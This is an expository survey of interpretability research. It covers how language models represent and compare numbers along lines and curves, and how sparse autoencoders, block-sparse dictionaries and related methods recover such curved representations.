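In September 2026, Hindupur and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. They gave the model prompts ending in phrases like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", using 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers in both orders, for 2,000 ordered pairs in total. Because Qwen reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, they used only pairs whose first digits differed, so that the first digit of the answer would show which number the model had chosen.

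At layer 13, the activations for the first number lie on a visible curve. The comparison nevertheless seems to need only one direction for each number. Hindupur and colleagues describe the computation as follows, where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers:

1. At the first number's last digit, the position along a direction u encodes y₁.
2. At the second number's last digit, the position along another direction, v₂, encodes y₂.
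3. In layer 14, one attention head looks back from the second number to the first, whatever its value, and copies y₁ onto a new direction, v₁.
4. The residual stream adds the copy to what is already there, giving v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers.
5. Neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to limited ranges of y₁ and y₂, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges.
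6. Neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these local comparisons and respond according to which number is larger across the whole range. They write the result along a single direction.

The copy needs its own direction because, if both numbers used the same one, their sum f(60) + f(10) would be the same in either order. The cosine similarity between the two directions, v₁ and v₂, was −0.08, so the two numbers lie along nearly perpendicular axes of a plane. A straight line across this plane separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest.

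A straight boundary could in principle settle the comparison in one step, so it isn't clear why the model makes local comparisons first. One reason may be that these neurons, like Llama's, multiply two readings, one of which acts as a gate, so each neuron responds within a limited region. The researchers identified the 12 neurons, six in each layer, that contributed most. Holding them at their original values clearly weakened the effect of swapping the plane.

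With three numbers, the model repeats the procedure as it processes them. At the second and third numbers, it records whether the current number is the largest so far. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues don't know exactly how the head selects that position.

### What the swaps show

In one example of the swaps, the first prompt contains 99 and 61, so the correct answer is 99, and the second contains 12 and 61, so the correct answer is 61. The swap copies the part that encodes 99 from the first prompt into the second. If the model uses that part to compare numbers, it should treat the second prompt's first number as the larger one and answer 12, which is wrong for both prompts. The table gives the share of 400 such swaps that produced the predicted answer.

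| Swapped part | Number that differs | First digit as predicted | Whole number as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | First | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| u only | First | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 13 | Second | 98.0% | 11.5% |
| v₂ only | Second | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | First | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | Second | 94.8% | 94.0% |
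| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | First | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | Second | 98.5% | 11.5% |

The result for u looks impressive, but it calls for caution because swapping this one direction worked far better than swapping the whole activation that contains it. Makelov and colleagues' example of a dormant path showed the same warning sign. Hindupur and colleagues found u with distributed alignment search, which they acknowledge can find shortcuts. A second training run found almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99), but a shortcut could be just as stable across runs.

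The evidence for v₂ and the plane is stronger. The direction v₂ is the top principal component at the second number, so it was not trained to change the answer. The researchers did consider its effect when they chose it over a learned direction that partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the second number. The plane works nearly as well as the whole activation, and never better, when judged by the first digit. Most of the information that decides the comparison at this point therefore lies in two dimensions out of 3,584.

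The last column shows what these directions leave out. In one example, the source prompt had 71 and 89, and the target prompt had 71 and 52. Swapping the whole activation at the second number carried over the last digit along with the outcome of the comparison, so the model produced 59, which combines the 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89. Swapping only v₂ produced 52, which means it changed the outcome of the comparison but left the digits of the second number intact.

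### Why comparison alone favours a ray

Hindupur, Fel and Ba studied this separation in November 2026, using a network small enough to analyse mathematically. It reads 100 random numbers from 1 to 1,000 and gives the largest so far after each one. Each number i has a learned vector Eᵢ with 128 dimensions. When the current number is q, the network attends to an earlier number k according to the score

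E_q·E_k / √128

and takes the average of the vectors, weighted by attention. It then chooses the answer j whose output vector Uⱼ has the largest dot product with that average. The network's accuracy was over 99.9%.

Suppose 7 comes after 9. The network can attend to 7 as well as to 9, so E₇·E₉ must be larger than E₇·E₇. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so E₉ must be longer than E₇. The same holds for every pair, so the vectors must get longer as the numbers increase.

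To get a margin, Hindupur, Fel and Ba require Eᵢ·Eᵢ₊₁ to be at least κ times Eᵢ·Eᵢ, where κ is greater than 1 and may vary from number to number. The smallest vectors that meet this requirement all point the same way:

Eᵢ₊₁ = κEᵢ

They lie on a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. As in Singh's proof, any sideways component would only add length.

This argument supports a straight line, but the need to compare numbers doesn't by itself determine whether the spacing is even or compressed. With a constant κ, each step is κ times as long as the previous one. If every comparison requires the same absolute gap in attention score, the steps must shrink instead, and the position of n grows roughly as √n. Singh's fixed margin between neighbours gave even spacing.

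### Why naming the number needs more

This network, at least, can't name a number from its position along a ray. If Eᵢ = aᵢp, where p is the ray's direction and aᵢ is positive, the score for answer j is aᵢ(p·Uⱼ). Changing aᵢ scales all the scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring answer is the same for every number.

The network needs something beyond the ray, but it doesn't need a curve. A straight line that misses the origin is enough. Put number i at (aᵢ, 1) and use the output vector (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²). The score for answer j is then

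2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

which is highest when j = i. For positions 1, 2 and 3, the number at position 2 gets scores of 3, 4 and 3, so the network names it correctly.

The trained network nevertheless learned a curve. It kept the curve when Hindupur, Fel and Ba replaced the output step with one that can tell apart numbers on a ray, so the need to name numbers doesn't explain the curve's shape. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the shape may come from the symmetry Karkada and colleagues described, in which similarity depends only on the distance between values.

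### Swapping order without identity

To analyse the curve, Hindupur, Fel and Ba split each vector into two perpendicular parts:

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

They call p the order direction and use PC1 for it. It holds 70% of the variance, and the numbers lie almost perfectly in order along it. The rest, rᵢ, should identify the number. For a current number q, the maximum m beats another number k by

a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q·(r_m − r_k)

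before scaling. If the first term is positive and larger in size than the second, the order part alone decides the comparison. This held for over 99% of all possible combinations, but for only 45% of those in which m and k were neighbours.

The intervention swapped one part of a number's vector at a time. For example, the network reads 300, and we replace one part of the vector for 300 with the corresponding part for 700. Later the network reads 500.

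- If we swap the order part, the network should treat the number as 700 but call it 300. It should therefore continue to answer 300 after reading 500.
- If we swap the rest, the network should treat the number as 300 but call it 700. It should answer 700 at first and switch to 500 after reading it.

The results followed this pattern, although the order swap often failed:

| Swapped part | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
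|---|---|---|
| Order part | 40% of positions | Under 1% |
| Everything else | Under 3% | 92% of positions |

Swapping the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. The order swap failed mostly when the inserted value was only slightly larger than a competing number. In those cases, the altered vector usually still received the highest attention score, but the network spread its attention too widely for that vector to determine the answer. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a new maximum with a smaller number and gave it the maximum's order part. The network output the smaller number as the maximum 87% of the time.

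Swaps along PC2 or random directions transferred neither order nor identity, but they were also much smaller, averaging 2.2 and 1.1 compared with 12.5 for PC1. The contrast between the two main swaps is better evidence, because each transferred what the other did not.

### A good probe along the wrong direction

A linear probe would not have found the order direction. Hindupur, Fel and Ba trained a ridge regression to predict the number from its vector, and it reached an R² of 0.981 on held-out numbers, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the order direction was only 0.216.

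That means the probe's combined weight outside the order direction was about 4.5 times as large as its weight along it. Regression finds the combination of coordinates that best predicts the number. If the numbers are unevenly spaced along PC1, the probe can correct the spacing using differences in other directions, which are small and so need large weights. The probe then predicts the number accurately along a direction that the network barely uses for comparison.

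Someone who intervened with this probe could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compare numbers along a line. If two vectors differ only along the order direction, swapping their components along the probe's direction would transfer just 0.216², or about 5%, of that difference.

Subtracting the average vector for the smaller half of the numbers from the average for the larger half was simpler and worked much better, giving a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 with PC1. Averages follow the main variation between small and large numbers, while regression weights also adjust to cancel errors. It would therefore make sense to compare the two directions before using a probe's weights to steer a model.

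### One curve, several projections

These results largely reconcile the evidence for lines with the evidence for curves. A line can be one projection of a curve, and different operations can use different projections. On the half circle of five values, for example, a network could compare values by the horizontal coordinate alone and use both coordinates to rotate one value into the next.

The logarithmic and linear accounts are compatible in the same way. In Qwen, f₁ and f₂ can be compressed while the comparison still depends on one straight direction per number. Other operations can use the rest of the geometry. GPT-J appears to do this when it adds numbers on a helix, and Claude does it when it rotates its character-count curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba suggest thinking of the manifold as clay that an operation can flatten, rather than as a crystal whose shape every operation must preserve.

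How attention compares vectors also affects whether an order direction appears. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba made attention depend on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, PC1 no longer followed numerical order, and its share of the variance fell from 70% to 2.7%. The network still reached 96.3% accuracy by some other method, which they didn't analyse.

### How far the results extend

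The small network shows that training can produce separate parts of a number's representation for order and identity. It has one attention layer with fixed query, key and value matrices, and its inputs are only random numbers. A large language model has many layers and uses numbers in many other ways, so its order and identity parts may not separate as cleanly.

The Qwen study covers one open-weight model and one operation, and nearly all of its tests use two-digit numbers. Because the numbers in each pair began with different digits, swapping a direction that encoded only the tens digit could have produced the same results. Testing pairs such as 43 and 47 would show whether the direction also encodes the last digit. The swaps show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs them. To find out whether the rest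 of the curve contributes, researchers could swap everything except these directions, as in the small network.

Other models may use different parts of a number's representation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) identified subspaces that control numerical answers in two models and tested the directions within them that best matched Fourier features. These directions reproduced 84% of the subspace's effect in Llama3.1-8B, but in the newer Gemma4-12B-it, the 11 best-matching directions reproduced only 23%.

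Units complicate the comparison further. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If a model converted both lengths to the same scale, its preference should depend mainly on the true difference between them. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference in log length predicted the model's preference with an R² of 0.69 over all pairs of metric lengths, but only 0.02 for lengths that were close together.

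Two simple cues did much better on those close pairs, with an R² of 0.76: which number was larger, ignoring the units, and which unit was larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first cue points to 110 cm and the second to 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues also found that changing the subspaces for these cues shifted the model's answers more effectively than changing the subspaces for the alternatives they tested. A direction that orders bare numbers may therefore supply only one of the two cues when the numbers have units.

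## Can such layouts be found without naming the variable first?

Researchers need a label for every input to compute centroids, train a probe or fit a shape, so these methods find only the layouts of variables they thought to label. Sparse autoencoders and related methods need no labels, and the features they learned led the researchers who studied line breaks in Claude to the right variables. However, a sparse autoencoder represents activations using single directions, so it splits a curve across several features that researchers then have to piece together.

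### Six directions around a circle

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where each d is a learned direction of length 1 and most of the feature activations f₁, f₂, … are zero. A common training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalises activity. In the simplest design, feature j has the activation max(0, wⱼ·x − tⱼ), so it stays silent until x lies far enough along wⱼ.

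Suppose the values of a variable lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has six directions, 60 degrees apart. With a suitable threshold, the feature at angle θⱼ responds to a point at angle θ with

fⱼ = 0.85 × max(0, 2 cos(θ − θⱼ) − 1).

Each feature is active within 60 degrees of its own direction. The table shows a point moving from one direction to the next.

| Angle of the point | Feature at 0° | Feature at 60° | Rebuilt distance from the centre |
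|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 15° | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| 30° | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| 45° | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Between neighboring directions, one feature fades as the next grows, and the rebuilt point moves smoothly. At each of the six directions, one feature switches off just as another switches on, and the rebuilt path makes a sharp 60-degree turn. The circle comes out as a flower with six petals. The reconstruction still accounts for 99.4% of the variance, so you can't tell from a good score that one variable has become six features.

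Four features at right angles, with no threshold, would reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the penalty on activity is lower with more features. With n evenly spaced directions and ideal coefficients, the activations needed for a perfect reconstruction add up to an average of (n/π) tan(π/n), which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.10 for six, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders of different sizes on a circle and found the same pattern, with the loss continuing to fall slightly as more features divided the circle among them.

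### When curves use up the dictionary

A small gain on a very common variable can be worth more than the discovery of a rare one. Michaud and colleagues model this as a budgeting problem. If variable i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ of the N features, the total loss is Σ pᵢL(nᵢ). They assume that L(n) falls as n^(−β) and that the ith most common variable has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, one more feature would help every variable equally, which gives

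nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of variables that receive any features grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many variables. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million variables.

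It isn't clear that real dictionaries behave this way. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and adding features kept helping up to at least 10,000. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, adding features stopped helping at about two per dimension. The circle suggests why. At a distance of 0.5, the six features above would never reach their thresholds, and at a distance of 2, each would respond over a wider range. Removing the thresholds avoids this, but then each feature covers half the circle and four are enough.

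Michaud and colleagues also searched existing dictionaries for directions that lie close together, as they would if many directions covered a circle. With 24 evenly spaced directions, for example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B contained few such pairs. In one dictionary they examined in more detail, one member of each pair never fired, and many of the other members responded to single digits or letters. InceptionV1 had far more close pairs, but these could be duplicates.

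Their estimate of α is less convincing. They infer a value of 0.5 to 0.7 from slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 in a plot of how often features fire, but in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. They leave open whether real dictionaries waste capacity on curves.

### A survey of curves in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, published in April 2026, tests what autoencoders do with curves in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues collected layer 19 activations from Llama-3.1-8B for nine variables, mostly with fixed templates such as "They are 40 years old." They then described the shape each variable formed in a PCA plot.

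| Variable | Reported shape | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Line | 150 |
| Age | Line | 99 |
| Formality of a text | Line | 1,000 |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 |
| Political leaning | One-dimensional | Varies |
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 |
| Year | Helix | 199 |
| Colour | Paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running around it | About 900 |
| Geographical coordinates | Branching tree | About 4,000 |

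The paper seems to use "line" for an open sequence of values, even if it curves, since it also describes Claude's twisting character-count curve as having a linear topology. The survey doesn't compare the plots with random smooth curves, so some of the bends may be the arches that any ordered data produce.

The steering tests are more informative. Bhalla and colleagues divided each variable into 5 to 10 bins and moved the activation in straight segments from one bin's centroid to the next. As the activation moved, the model's next word after a sentence about the temperature outside shifted gradually from "freezing" to "burning". This test is close to the straight-segment control that Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments lacked. Because the path was made of straight segments, the result is evidence that the centroids are ordered, but not that a smooth curve connects them.

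### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold that sits in k dimensions.

| Regime | Active features | Relation between features in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same k or fewer for every value | They fire together |
| Shattering | A different one, or very few, for each stretch | They exclude one another |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets, with many more than k in total | Mixed |

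To measure how well a dictionary captures a manifold, they first pick the feature whose direction explains the most variance in the manifold, then repeatedly add the one that explains the most of what remains. They switch off all other features and compute the R² of the reconstruction. If the dictionary captures the manifold, R² should be close to its maximum after k features.

They tested the measure on artificial data made by adding together points from known circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes. The shapes were captured best when an intermediate number of features could be active at once, since too few shattered the shapes and too many diluted them.

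The Llama test used autoencoders of five common types, each with 32,768 or 65,536 features and trained on 500 million tokens. The analysis included only those that explained over 85% of the variance. Averaged over the manifolds and designs, the score kept rising well beyond k features before it levelled off, which indicates dilution. The criterion is somewhat strict because features can't have negative activations, so a circle centred on the origin, with k = 2, needs at least three features to reach every point. But this effect is too small to explain how far beyond k the score kept rising.

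The features for years are an example of dilution. Some responded to a particular decade, while others responded to years with the same last digit and so didn't represent a single stretch of the timeline. The second kind would make sense if the model represents years partly with the base-10 circles it uses for other numbers.

Different autoencoders divided the same manifold differently, and their feature directions matched poorly. Their feature activations matched much better when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on points from one manifold. A single feature may therefore be an artifact of training even when the group it belongs to is not.

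### Putting the pieces back together

The search that found the weekday circles grouped features with similar directions. This can fail even on our circle, where neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and opposite ones −1. Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they fire. They set sₐ to 1 if feature a is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

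p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hₐ accounts for how often feature a fires overall, and Jₐᵦ for whether a and b fire together more or less often than expected from the other features. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same manifold. Negative couplings count because features that cover different pieces of the same curve tend not to fire together.

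The researchers compared five measures of similarity on the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups best. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. However, the test was very small, with only nine features, and the researchers had used labels to select them.

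Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. It also found a group nobody had looked for that seems to encode the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because diluted features give mixed signals.

Variables that tend to occur together are another problem. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) measured how well different methods recover 128 known shapes from their sums, using one version of the data in which the shapes occurred independently and another in which some tended to occur together.

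| Method | Mean R², independent | Mean R², correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

They didn't include the Ising method in this comparison, but report that a similar analysis had little success on their autoencoders for vision models.

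### Blocks instead of directions

The last row of the table comes from a method that groups directions during training. Fel and colleagues introduced block-sparse dictionaries in June 2026, in the study that also examined InceptionV1's curve detectors. Each entry in the dictionary is a block of b directions, D_g, and an activation's position within that block is a list of b numbers, z_g. The objective is to minimise

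½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

The penalty counts active blocks, so once a block is active, its coordinates can take any values, positive or negative, without increasing the penalty. A circle needs one block of two directions, and splitting it among several blocks has no benefit. Because finding the exact minimum is impractical, two of the three versions keep the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖. The third shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero.

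On artificial data with 128 shapes, the best block for each shape reached an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version. An ordinary autoencoder reached 0.53, even with as many features per shape as the shape had dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram got 0.77 for one version using one fixed setting, whereas Fel and colleagues chose the best setting for each method.

To compare dictionaries on real activations, Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit an activation from the vision model DINOv3 at a fixed accuracy. Some of these bits identify the active entries. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 would take about 247 bits. But larger blocks need more coordinates, and the total was usually lowest with two to four directions per block.

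They also report that concepts in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average, even when each block has 16 dimensions available. That figure uses the stable rank, which is low whenever one direction dominates. It depends heavily on the choice of measure, since two of the three versions use about ten of the 16 dimensions by the effective rank, which they also report.

Blocks can still split a shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries that differed only in their random starting points. In each, some shapes needed two blocks, which usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run. Splitting occurred even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Making overlapping blocks compete for the same shape during training raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

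Researchers also have to choose the block size in advance. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match them to the right shapes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead adds a penalty for using more dimensions than a block needs. Under the paper's assumptions, the best solution places a whole feature in a single block.

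Most of the evidence on real networks comes from vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video less well, because representations there may have hierarchical or temporal structure.

### Reading a whole function

Some variables aren't single numbers. A model that predicts the next number in a sequence has a degree of belief in every possible number, and a game-playing model may assign a value to every position on a board. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call such a function over a space a feature field. A linear field probe reads it with a separate weight vector w(p) for each point p of the space:

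f(p) ≈ w(p)·h

As p moves through the space, w(p) traces a shape in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that this shape determines which functions a linear readout can produce. For example, if w(p) = (cos p, sin p), the readout can produce only functions of the form A cos p + B sin p, which have one peak per turn. A belief divided between two opposite directions would need extra coordinates, such as cos 2p and sin 2p. If w(p) moves along a straight line, the readout can only rise or fall steadily with p.

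Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to recognise the mean of a number sequence. The probes' directions change smoothly with the mean, so they form a field of this kind. The LessWrong post *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* lists four properties of such a field: the probes must separate the values, their directions must vary smoothly, directions interpolated between trained values must also work, and each probe must transfer only to nearby values.

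The interpolation test is the most useful of these for detecting a continuous layout because it includes values that have no probe of their own. The method extends supervised probing to richer variables, but someone still has to guess the variable, name the space and supply the labels.

### Naming the shape afterwards

A discovered group has no name, and choosing one can bring back the problem that the unsupervised search was meant to avoid. If a researcher compares the order of points along a curve with 20 unrelated quantities, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to match, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. Searching thousands of groups and displaying the tidiest raises the risk further. The grouping can also make tidy plots more likely, because features that take over from one another in sequence tend to form an arch.

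It helps to fix the group and its name before testing them on new inputs. Fel and colleagues did part of this for lighting. They rendered twelve objects under a moving virtual sun, then ranked DINOv3 blocks by how closely they followed the known lighting. On all twelve objects, one block tracked brightness and another tracked the amount of shadow. The renderer supplies exact labels, but the researchers chose and tested the blocks on the same series. Choosing them on six objects and testing them on the other six would be a stronger test. The closest match was also between brightness and the block's overall strength, a single number that an ordinary feature could supply.

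Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, separate selection from testing more carefully. They use object labels to guide the training of blocks, choose the best blocks for each category on one set of images, and score them on 1,500 other images. For categories they left out of the guidance, a single block detected the object in 66.1% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 59.2% without their full method. The false alarm rate was about 5% in both cases.

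They also had AI models judge whether the image regions that activated a block most strongly shared a specific meaning. The judges didn't know which method had produced each block. Every block counted towards the result, including the unclear ones, which guards against picking attractive examples. However, the strongest responses show only what a block detects, not whether positions within it have an order.

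A similar blind test could check whether the order along the curve matches the proposed quantity. Researchers would take new texts from points along the curve, shuffle them, and ask judges to rank them by that quantity without seeing their positions. For the measurement-error group in Llama, the judges would rank scientific passages by how uncertain the measurements are. If their ranking agreed with the order along the curve, that would support the proposed name, especially if rival quantities such as passage length or technical vocabulary predicted the order less well.

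Repeating the search with a new dictionary would show whether the group depends on one training run. Testing whether the model uses the group requires interventions, which may have to cover several groups at once. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from vision models, most features were split among so many blocks that they saw an effect only after removing quite a few together.
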